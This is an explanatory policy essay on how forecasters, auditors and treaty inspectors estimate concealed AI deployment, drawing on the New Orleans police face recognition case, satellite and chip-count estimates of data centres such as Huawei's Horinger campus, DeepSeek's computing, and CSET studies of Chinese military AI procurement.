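# Measuring AI deployment that states and firms conceal

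## What is being measured and why it is hidden

Measuring concealed artificial intelligence (AI) deployment means estimating which AI systems governments and companies have, what they do with them and how often something goes wrong, when the owners withhold this information or give false answers. Forecasters and auditors attempt this, and inspectors under any future AI treaty would too. *Capability* here means what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone uses it. *Deployment* means putting a system to work on real tasks, inside or outside the organisation that has it. Buying a system, possessing it and using it are also separate facts, and in New Orleans they diverged completely.

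Bryan Lagarde, a former New Orleans police officer, founded the nonprofit Project NOLA to watch for crime through cameras on private businesses. In early 2023 he used an $87,000 bequest to buy cameras that recognise faces. Software compared passers-by with a watch list he had compiled and sent the name and location of each match to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement about two years later. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and paid it nothing, so a search of municipal purchases would not have found the cameras. A 2022 city ordinance allowed police to search for a face only by sending a still image to a state facility, and required them to report these searches to the city council. The police reported none of the arrests that came from live alerts.

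The data the council did receive suggested that hardly anyone used the technology. According to Verite News' *NOPD use of facial recognition leads to zero arrests in nine months* (2023), police data for October 2022 to July 2023 listed 13 searches and no arrests. The live alerts were already running by then. Project NOLA has since claimed at least 34 arrests, but nobody can check that figure because nobody publishes a full list of cases. The department told The Washington Post that it "does not own, rely on, manage, or condone" the system. Nobody disputes that the department doesn't own the system, but the police reports and emails that the newspaper gathered suggest that it relied on it.

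The end of the practice is as hard to date as its beginning. In April 2025 the police superintendent asked Project NOLA to turn off the alerts, but Stanley (2026), in *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law*, cites emails from that November in which officers were still sending in photographs of suspects. Stanley works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns against the technology, but the emails came from a public records request. The department dismissed a complaint about them because it said such requests were not a "use" of face recognition. Stanley says Chicago and Detroit, by contrast, invested in similar technology but never turned it on because they realised how much opposition it would cause.

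### The steps from research to use

An AI system usually passes through five steps. Research establishes that something can work. Purchase or in-house development gives an organisation its own system. Testing shows how the system performs in a limited trial. Fielding gives the system to the people who are meant to work with it and authorises them to use it. Use is what those people actually do with it.

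Official categories do not always separate these steps. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to list their AI systems each year. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has four stages: pre-deployment (development and acquisition), pilot, deployed and retired. A system is deployed if an agency has it "actively authorized or utilized". Under that wording, an authorized system that nobody uses counts the same as one that staff use every hour.

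Evidence that an organisation has an AI system does not prove that it uses the system, or show what for. Police in Tampa put live face recognition on the streets in 2001, but when the ACLU obtained the logs, the department admitted that it had not used the software for months. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude was publicly known to be the only model from a major AI company available on the US military's classified systems. The military's use of Claude during the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, became known only because two unnamed sources told reporters, as Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) recounts. Axios could not confirm what Claude had done in the raid, and Anthropic would not comment. An order to stop using a system also does not prove that use has ended. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*,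 relays a report that US forces used Claude in strikes on Iran hours after President Trump had told federal agencies to drop it.

Even if most systems at each stage go on to the next, most purchases may never lead to regular use. For example, if 70% of purchased systems reach testing, 70% of those reach the field and 70% of those see regular use (invented figures), only about 34% of purchases end in regular use.

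Organisations can also skip the purchase or the public release. The New Orleans police used a system they never bought, and AI developers use their own models before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) focuses on models that do privileged tasks inside the developer, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure. Outsiders can see when a model is released, but they get no such signal when it is used internally. Most legal duties also begin only at release, a gap that *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes.

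### Why states hide, and why they show off

Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, study those that do not, which they call clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s, the United States could secretly track Soviet missile submarines. A spy ring told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of that ability. Secrecy also has a drawback, because a capability cannot deter a rival that does not know about it. An earlier essay, Green and Long (2017), *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine to deter any attack but does not tell anyone about it.

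*Conceal or Reveal?* argues that whether a state hides a military capability depends on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary is likely to respond once it knows. A state keeps a unique capability secret when the adversary could easily counter it. Green and Long give the example of Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme of the 1980s for jamming Soviet command systems, whose weak points the Soviets could have repaired fairly easily. By contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States published its intercepts of Soviet air defence radio. The interception technique was hardly unique, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was slow to change.

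The evidence for this rule is thin in places. The main test is a single extended case study of Cold War antisubmarine warfare, and some of the shorter examples rely on allegations from foreign intelligence services. Still, the logic applies fairly directly to AI. A state loses little by letting rivals know about a large computing site, because knowing about it does not disable it. But a tool that exploits a particular flaw in a rival's software is worthless once the rival fixes the flaw. If the rule holds, observers of states will disproportionately miss the capabilities that would stop working if they were seen.

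States also exaggerate, to deter rivals or to make them waste money. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a partial glimpse of a new weapon can provoke competitors into spending on defences against something they only half understand. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, a response to Green and Long, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warship designers put missiles and antennae on deck, where everyone could see them, while American ships carried better missiles hidden inside the hull. Anyone who counted only visible weapons would have ranked the two navies in the wrong order. Holmes also objects to calling hardware such as a tank a capability, because the capability is what a crew can do with it.

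### Why firms and agencies hide, and why they boast

Outside the military, the clearest motive for concealment is often legal exposure. OMB forbids agencies to leave a system off their public lists merely to conceal inefficiency, violations of law or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. Officials may well have named these motives because they had seen agencies act on them.

Commercial secrecy and fear of public anger matter more to AI developers. Charnock and colleagues describe the risks a company takes by disclosing how it uses AI internally. Competitors might learn where in the training process it relies on models, or hear of a new training run well before the release. Regulators and the public might object to how little human supervision the models get. The company can reduce the commercial risk by giving the details only to regulators or trusted outsiders, but Charnock and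 colleagues concede that no such arrangement fully removes the risk to its reputation. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. Participants also named pressures against secrecy, including the need to sell products, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

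Exaggerating a firm's use of AI can lead to fraud charges. Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued him for fraud in 2025. Nate raised over $42 million between spring 2019 and December 2022, according to SEC (2025). Holland & Knight (2025), a law firm's summary of the allegations, says Saniger claimed automation rates above 90% when the true rate was "essentially zero", and had engineers stand by during demonstrations to complete the test purchases. The SEC also alleges in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* that the company relied largely on contract workers who typed in orders by hand.

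Those are allegations, and the parallel criminal case rests on charges too. According to the Department of Justice, Nate had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it. An outsider who looked at its purchases and staff would have drawn the wrong conclusion about its use of AI. Prosecutors, quoted by SC Media, also say that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and called the data a trade secret. So secrecy is weak evidence that something impressive is being hidden. Fortune (2024) reported two earlier cases in which the SEC found that the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions had made false statements about their purported use of AI.

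### What each observer needs

A forecaster needs a probability and, later, a *resolution*, which is a ruling, under stated rules, on whether the event happened. When the event is hidden, the ruling is as hard to make as the forecast. For example, if a question on whether New Orleans police would use live face recognition in 2024 had been settled from the council's reports at the end of that year, it would have wrongly resolved to "no".

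An auditor has to judge a named organisation. Knowing that a tenth of comparable firms conceal something does little to help the auditor decide whether this one does, and a false accusation would harm it. Missing one large system can make the whole judgement wrong, because a major internal deployment that was never announced may account for a disproportionate share of the developer's risk, a point Charnock and colleagues take from earlier work on auditing.

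For a treaty monitor, timing matters as much as accuracy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the monitor's job into checking that a state's declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. It focuses on projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The *detection lag*, the time between an event and the observer's learning of it, was about two years in New Orleans, which was soon enough for a newspaper to force a review. A treaty monitor with the same lag would learn of a six-month violation long after it had ended.

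### Observed cases and true cases

All three work from counts of what somebody noticed. In words, expected observed cases equal true cases multiplied by the detection probability, plus false alarms. In symbols:

E[O] = N × p + F

Here N is the number of true cases. The *detection probability*, p, is the chance that a given method detects a real case within a given time. The *false alarm rate* is the chance that the method flags a case where there is none. F, the expected number of false alarms, is this rate multiplied by the number of non-cases the observer examines.

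Suppose there are 100 true cases a year and no false alarms, and that better reporting raises detection from 20% to 40%.

| True cases a year | Detection probability | Expected observed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20 |
| 100 | 40% | 40 |
| 200 | 20% | 40 |

The observed count doubles even though actual deployment has not changed. Someone who sees only that count cannot tell whether detection improved or deployment doubled. An independent estimate of p, the probability of detection, would help distinguish the two. Statisticians can sometimes get one by comparing overlapping lists of cases.

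FedScoop reports that US agencies disclosed about 3,600 uses of AI in the federal inventory for 2025, nearly 70% more than in the previous round. Part of the rise came from NASA, which broadened its disclosures about research and development. The total also includes pilots, systems still in development and retired systems, so it is not a count of deployed systems.

False alarms do the most damage when real cases are rare. The *base rate* is how often a kind of event happens in a defined set of comparable cases. If 100 of 1,000 organisations conceal a system, the base rate is 10%. A method that catches 40% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 will produce 40 correct reports and 45 false ones, so more than half of the organisations it flags are innocent.

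### The main proxies

The owner of a hidden system will not supply the count, so every estimate starts from a *proxy*, something observable that stands in for a hidden quantity. Power supply, cooling equipment and chip shipments are proxies for computing power. In New Orleans, the physical trace was a street camera with flashing lights and a product code that reporters could read. Tenders, budgets, job advertisements and military doctrine indicate an intention to acquire or use a system, though there was no tender in New Orleans. Leaks, whistleblowers and interviews give the most direct evidence of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists them among the ways to learn about secret internal systems, which are harder to monitor than released ones. Compulsory registers and incident reports show what organisations admit is reportable, and the New Orleans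 police did not admit that their system was.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite pictures and open-source information as supplements to more robust methods: whistleblower programmes, interviews, intelligence work, security features built into chips, and monitoring devices attached to chips. Much of that hardware does not exist yet, and a state determined to hide its programme could refuse to install it.

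## The case for measuring data centres and chips

A government that turns inspectors away still cannot easily hide a very large building from satellites. Researchers who trust physical evidence therefore measure a large AI programme by its buildings, power supplies, cooling equipment and chips, which outsiders can count whether or not the owner is honest. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, does this in a free database of AI data centres. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a one-gigawatt (GW) site draws enough electricity for about a million American homes, and the largest sites cost tens of billions of dollars. Satellite pictures are far cheaper. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), puts the commercial price at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square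 kilometre.

Someone who notices cleared land can also learn of a data centre long before it reaches full size. At the sites Epoch AI tracked in 2025, the time from breaking ground to reaching one gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years.

### Finding a site and counting its fans

According to the *Methodology* for Epoch AI's database, researchers usually start with company announcements, news reports, social media and other people's lists, and then look for the building in satellite pictures. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they scanned pictures of the county and found a large patch of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings on it from their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an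 electrical substation nearby.

Because the search relies on tips, it is less likely to find a site that nobody has mentioned. Epoch AI accepts that it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a lot of computing power.

Once the researchers have a sharp enough picture, they count the cooling units and the fans on each one. Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that they focus on cooling because they often have little direct information about power. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much electricity the building can use. Epoch AI took the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and worked out how capacity depends on the type of unit, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. Two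 formulas then give the power:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of the site's total power capacity to its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting.

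At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gave the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. The industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts of heat removed for every three gallons a minute, which puts the permit's figure at just under 212 MW, within 1% of the model's. Cooling capacity lies between IT power and total facility power, so with a PUE of 1.2 the building's computers could draw between 175 and 210 MW.

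The next step is to convert power into chips:

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

One overhead covers the other parts of each server, such as memory and networking, and the other covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips not made by Nvidia, together they multiply a chip's power draw by 1.74. A chip that draws 1,000 watts (an invented figure) would need 1,740 watts of the building's IT power, so 100 MW of IT power could run about 57,000 such chips.

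Finally, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the peak speed of each and divides by the speed of an Nvidia H100. The result is in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI usually has to guess the type of chip, based on when the building opened and what its owner was buying at the time. For instance, if Microsoft opened a building by the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes that it holds Nvidia B200s.

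### How wrong the estimates can be

A cooling unit can run at different settings, so its true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, the model was almost exactly right. Where it had another reference value, such as a power estimate from a known number of chips, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time.

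These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. The errors were larger before Epoch AI adjusted the model using the reference data, so the comparison partly measures how well the model fits the sites used to adjust it. Reference values also exist only for sites about which someone has disclosed information, and concealed sites may differ from these.

Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much bigger error. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The implausible figure exposed the mistake, but a smaller error of the same kind might have gone unnoticed. Amazon's standard buildings pose the opposite problem, because they have no obvious fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.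 Epoch AI expects that design to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

Documents help to catch such errors. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists how many there are and how much power each supplies. Backup power is often enough to run the whole site, but at the largest AI data centres it increasingly falls far short of that. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources, including direct reports of power capacity and its own cooling and chip models. Their estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

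Satellite pictures can also show where documents are wrong. The FAS study compared pictures with official accounts of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies at both. FAS concludes that nobody should rely on company announcements, construction timelines or permits alone. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's database, so the study is not a fully independent endorsement of the method. The study also reports an objection from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The Omaha result answers the objection about power fairly well. Heim and Pilz still seem to be right about chip type, because Epoch AI gets that from sales records rather than from pictures.

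### Horinger: a site in a less open country

Measurement is harder in China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* that published estimates of the country's total data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. The biggest tenant does not file American-style annual accounts, and several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Everlyn and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells its own estimates, so they have a reason to stress how poor the alternatives are.

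Epoch AI tested its method on a campus that Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has built at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) excludes the north zone, which has far fewer cooling towers, because modern AI servers tend to use over ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average and so need more cooling. The other two zones have four apparently complete buildings, with cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

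They looked for signs that a building was running. One picture seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment and the blades move in between. Epoch AI also looks for parked cars, as it did at Meta's Eagle Mountain data centre in the United States. The table is based on the site's database entry, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

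| Date | Change at the site | Total IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Building 1 running | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| May 2026 | Building 4 running | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | Building 5 running | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (forecast) | Building 2 opens | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (forecast) | Building 6 opens | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The dates up to August 2026 are when the pictures were taken, so each building may have started weeks or months earlier. The forecast for Building 2 is based on a local government announcement that the builders had filed for completion in September, plus three months to install the servers.

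With Building 2 open, Epoch AI counts the four buildings in the original estimate as 216 MW rather than 286 MW. It gets the lower figure by multiplying their capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district. Analysts cannot check that share from satellite images. If the racks in Huawei's buildings are fuller than the district average, the estimate is too low.

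The chips add more uncertainty. Cottier and Bye inferred which chips probably filled each building from estimates of Huawei's sales and an assumed four-month delay between sale and installation. They estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs are now operating. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, and the total comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents. Their 90% confidence interval, the range they think 90% likely to contain the true number, runs from 36,000 to 141,000.

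Even so, the estimate is precise enough to answer some questions. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the most computing power of any site in Epoch AI's estimates, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger has about 7% of that, or 13% at the top of its estimated range. Comparing power alone would be misleading, because Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but its chips do much less computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, Eagle Mountain has less power than Horinger (133 MW) but nearly twice the computing capacity.

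Cottier and Bye checked their result against Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11% of the relevant stock of 910Cs, which seems plausible. The check is weak because they had already used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

They also searched China's main data centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. That is hard to reconcile with a July 2026 news report, *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026), which relays a claim that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site containing only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. Chip sales can help test the claim. At Horinger, each chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts of IT power. Allowing for cooling, a full one-gigawatt site with similar chips would need roughly 475,000 of them, more than half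 the 910Cs Huawei had sold by the end of March. So it is likely that most of the site is still empty, that many of its chips come from elsewhere, or that the report exaggerates.

### Following the chips instead of the buildings

In November 2025, Epoch AI's database covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered worldwide. Epoch AI rounded the share it had located to 15%. By 3 December 2026, it had located an estimated 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The database now has 96 sites.

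The probability of detecting a hidden site could be higher or lower than 46%. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centres that opened before 2024 and prioritises large ones, so much of the other 54% may be in buildings that nobody is hiding. But a state that wanted to hide a site would avoid building one that looks like those in the database.

Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, prefer to track the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they argue that developers will be able to split a training run between many sites. Google had already trained its early Gemini models across several data centres. A run that needs 100,000 H100s could use 20 sites with 5,000 each, and a state set on breaking a treaty could easily afford it even if this made the run 30%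 more expensive. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide each of those clusters, provided it had the chips. More efficient training methods make the problem worse. They cite an estimate that a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

The supply of chips is much easier to watch, because only a few companies can make them. Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, monitors would first locate all AI chips, through declarations and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keep track of them. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Alternatively, monitors could verify a new chip's location from how quickly it responds to servers around the world. Each chip would need a secret key for this, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Inspections could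 start immediately if governments allowed them, but Scher and Thiergart expect it to take two to five years to introduce chips with stronger security and replace older ones. Even with these chips, their plan includes monitoring data centres.

A scarce component can also limit how many chips a country could make in secret. Huawei's chip output depends on high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

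The weak point in measuring chips is tracking them after they leave the factory. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other servers for the inspectors to find. Sales records don't show where chips end up, either. In one recent financial year, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to Singapore, but only 2% came from goods shipped there.

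Epoch AI already does a version of the chip count without anyone's cooperation. It estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or supplied, and then who owns them. The hardest part is dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers. A separate document, also called *Methodology*, explains that Nvidia says about half of its data centre revenue comes from a handful of very large customers but does not give their shares. Epoch AI takes the shares from financial analysts and checks them against what the customers say they spend. For example, analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen, which seemed wrong for a company rapidly expanding its AI, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%.

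By the end of 2025, five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google had about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to some 5 million H100 chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing power they rent abroad. Everyone else owned less than a quarter. This group includes smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects and research laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, which has no full breakdown.

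These figures depend heavily on company accounts, which listed companies have a legal duty to get right. A secret chip factory would not appear in those accounts. The counts of chips and buildings also overlap in places. Epoch AI estimates xAI's chip holdings from xAI's data centres, so the two counts cannot confirm each other there. Epoch AI says it uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when estimating what is inside a data centre.

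### DeepSeek's account of its own computing

In early 2025, outsiders tried to use estimates of chip holdings to check what DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, had said about itself. In a December 2024 paper, DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that came to $5.576 million. DeepSeek released a second model, R1, in January, and days later Nvidia lost over $600 billion of its market value in a single day. Many commentators concluded that advanced AI did not need huge numbers of chips.

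SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, according to a CSIS summary. These included at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. SemiAnalysis also estimated that they had spent $1.63 billion on servers, nearly 300 times the cost in the paper.

The two figures measure different things, and both could be true. DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run, as its paper made clear, and left out the hundreds of earlier experiments and the computing needed to serve users. The run's 2.788 million GPU-hours would take less than 12 days on 10,000 H800s, and 50,000 chips could supply that many in less than three days. The estimate of the company's holdings was therefore consistent with DeepSeek's account of the run, but it showed that the run's cost was a poor guide to what a competitor would need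 to build such a company.

The type of chip was more disputed. The H800 was a version of the H100 that Nvidia had altered to comply with US export controls, and Chinese firms could buy it legally until October 2023. The H100 was never legal in China. If DeepSeek had used H100s, saying so would have meant admitting that US law had been broken, so its word alone was weak evidence. The analyst Ben Thompson found better evidence in the model's design. Many of its efficiency techniques are most useful when chips exchange data slowly, which is the H800's main limitation. CSIS considers this strong evidence that DeepSeek used many H800s and that they were sufficient to train V3, but not that it had no other chips. Some Chinese media reported that it trained R1 on H100s.

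As DeepSeek's app became popular, the service suffered outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it far more likely that the company had run short of computing power. A shortage is possible even if the larger estimate of its holdings is right, because serving millions of people can take much more computing than training the model they use.

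### What the chips are doing

An exact count of the chips in every building would not show what they were for. The vapour above a cooling tower at Horinger looks the same whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models, but Cottier and Bye expect it to serve many different users.

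Knowing who owns the chips also doesn't show who uses them or for what. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from larger companies, and the arrangement for a particular data centre is often secret. The large owners rent out some of their chips, use others to develop and run their own models, and use the rest for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI says it is "quite unclear" which of these takes the most. Epoch AI's newer *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, but it combines research, training and serving users in one total, which would stay the same if a company moved half its chips from serving customers to a secret research project.

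Different tasks draw electricity in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to use these patterns to identify tasks that a well-resourced state was trying to disguise. They propose letting inspectors briefly see some of the code, so that the inspectors can learn what each declared task looks like from outside.

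## The case for reading procurement records and doctrine

Satellite images rarely show what a computer is for, but its buyer usually has to explain its purpose to someone. A military unit that wants software to find submarines must describe the job to the companies that might write it, and its commanders must teach officers how they expect to fight with it. Both tasks produce documents, many of which are public, even in China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University, has collected tens of thousands of purchasing records from China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and from state-owned defence companies.

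### Why a secretive army advertises

The PLA has reason to publish its AI requirements because it wants a wider choice of suppliers. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) explains that China's defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology, so the PLA increasingly looks to commercial companies. An army that buys only from a few state-owned arms makers can send them its requirements privately, but the PLA cannot do this with companies it has never heard of, and those companies cannot quote a price until they know what it wants.

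The resulting requests can be very specific. One unit asked for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and swap people's faces in videos. Another wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. A request about testing encryption mentioned what was probably MISTY1, a standard that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA wants to read old messages it has intercepted.

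China could plant a few false procurement requests to mislead foreign readers, but planting thousands would make companies waste money on bids and put off the suppliers the PLA is trying to attract. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou counted 3,789 organisations that had bid for AI-related military work over two years. Even a small contract is worth winning, because it can lead to others that the PLA never advertises.

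### How CSET found the AI contracts

CSET's first large study of these records is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows the method clearly. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) gathered 66,207 records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts. They searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and found 523 matches. On closer reading they threw out 180, some because the Chinese word for "learning" had matched military education as well as machine learning. That left 343 contracts, or 1.9% of the public total.

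The 343 included 121 for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, 63 for intelligence and surveillance, 38 for maintenance and logistics, and 29 for information operations and electronic warfare. Most of the suppliers were private companies founded after 2010, so an analyst who watched only the famous arms makers would have missed them. Only 8% of the suppliers appeared on American sanctions or export control lists.

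The study's estimate of total spending is much weaker. The PLA spends about $86 billion a year on equipment, and 1.9% of that is $1.6 billion. Fedasiuk and colleagues treat this as a likely minimum for AI, because research and secret programmes would add to it. But 1.9% is AI's share of the number of contracts, not of their value, and the AI contracts were small. The 205 with prices averaged $240,000, or roughly $49 million in total. Adjusting for contracts without prices and for a full year raises this to about $120 million. The remaining 90% or more of the estimate assumes that AI takes the same share of unseen spending.

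For 2023 and 2024, CSET used much longer lists of search terms and OpenAI's large language model GPT-4.1-mini. McFaul and colleagues first used keywords to find contract award announcements that might involve AI. They then classified each announcement twice, by checking its title against a second set of keywords and by having the model compare the document with a written definition of AI-related purchases. They accepted the result if the two methods agreed; otherwise, a person read the document and decided. The model also extracted the prices, winners and bidders, and the researchers checked some of its output by hand.

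CSET ended up with 2,857 award notices and 1,560 winning organisations. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. CSET looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned, and together they won 764 contracts. State-owned companies won fewer but larger contracts, worth $747,340 on average, compared with $170,048 for the companies that did not describe themselves as state-owned. Ownership is uncertain, though, because CSET relied on what companies said about themselves.

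Probasco and colleagues studied an earlier stage of procurement over the same two years. They collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals, which invite suppliers to bid for a job, and used GPT-4.1-mini to translate them into English. The researchers then read many of them and checked the translations against the Chinese text.

| Study | AI-related records | Period | Stage of buying |
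|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 343 | April to November 2020 | Contract awarded |
| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 | 2023 and 2024 | Contract awarded |
| Probasco and colleagues | More than 9,000 | 2023 and 2024 | Supplier sought |

### What the requests revealed

Many of the requests in the 2026 study concerned the sea. PLA units wanted to combine data from different sensors to track ships, recognise submarines by their sound, and predict the water temperatures that affect sonar. Probasco and colleagues link this interest to the superiority of American submarines, which could matter greatly in a war over Taiwan. They also found requests for tools to track satellites, jam communications, monitor mobile phones and influence foreign opinion. It was unclear from the requests whether the phones belonged to soldiers, civilians or others.

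Probasco and colleagues declined to report how many requests fell into each category, because some were too vague to classify and others covered several techniques or tasks. One request, for more than 1,000 cameras, more than 250 drones and more than 130 pairs of translation glasses, could count as surveillance, robotics, translation or all three. They instead describe only where they noticed "a concentration of effort". This avoids false precision, but readers can't check whether the concentration is real or measure whether it changes from year to year.

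Later notices show how quickly the PLA takes an interest in a new commercial model. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. By March, a military unit in Anhui Province had requested a system for practising cyber operations that would work with DeepSeek and other large models and offer "intelligent attack" functions (McFaul and Bresnick, *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, CSET Emerging Technology Observatory, April 2026). In August 2025, another unit requested a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. A further request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

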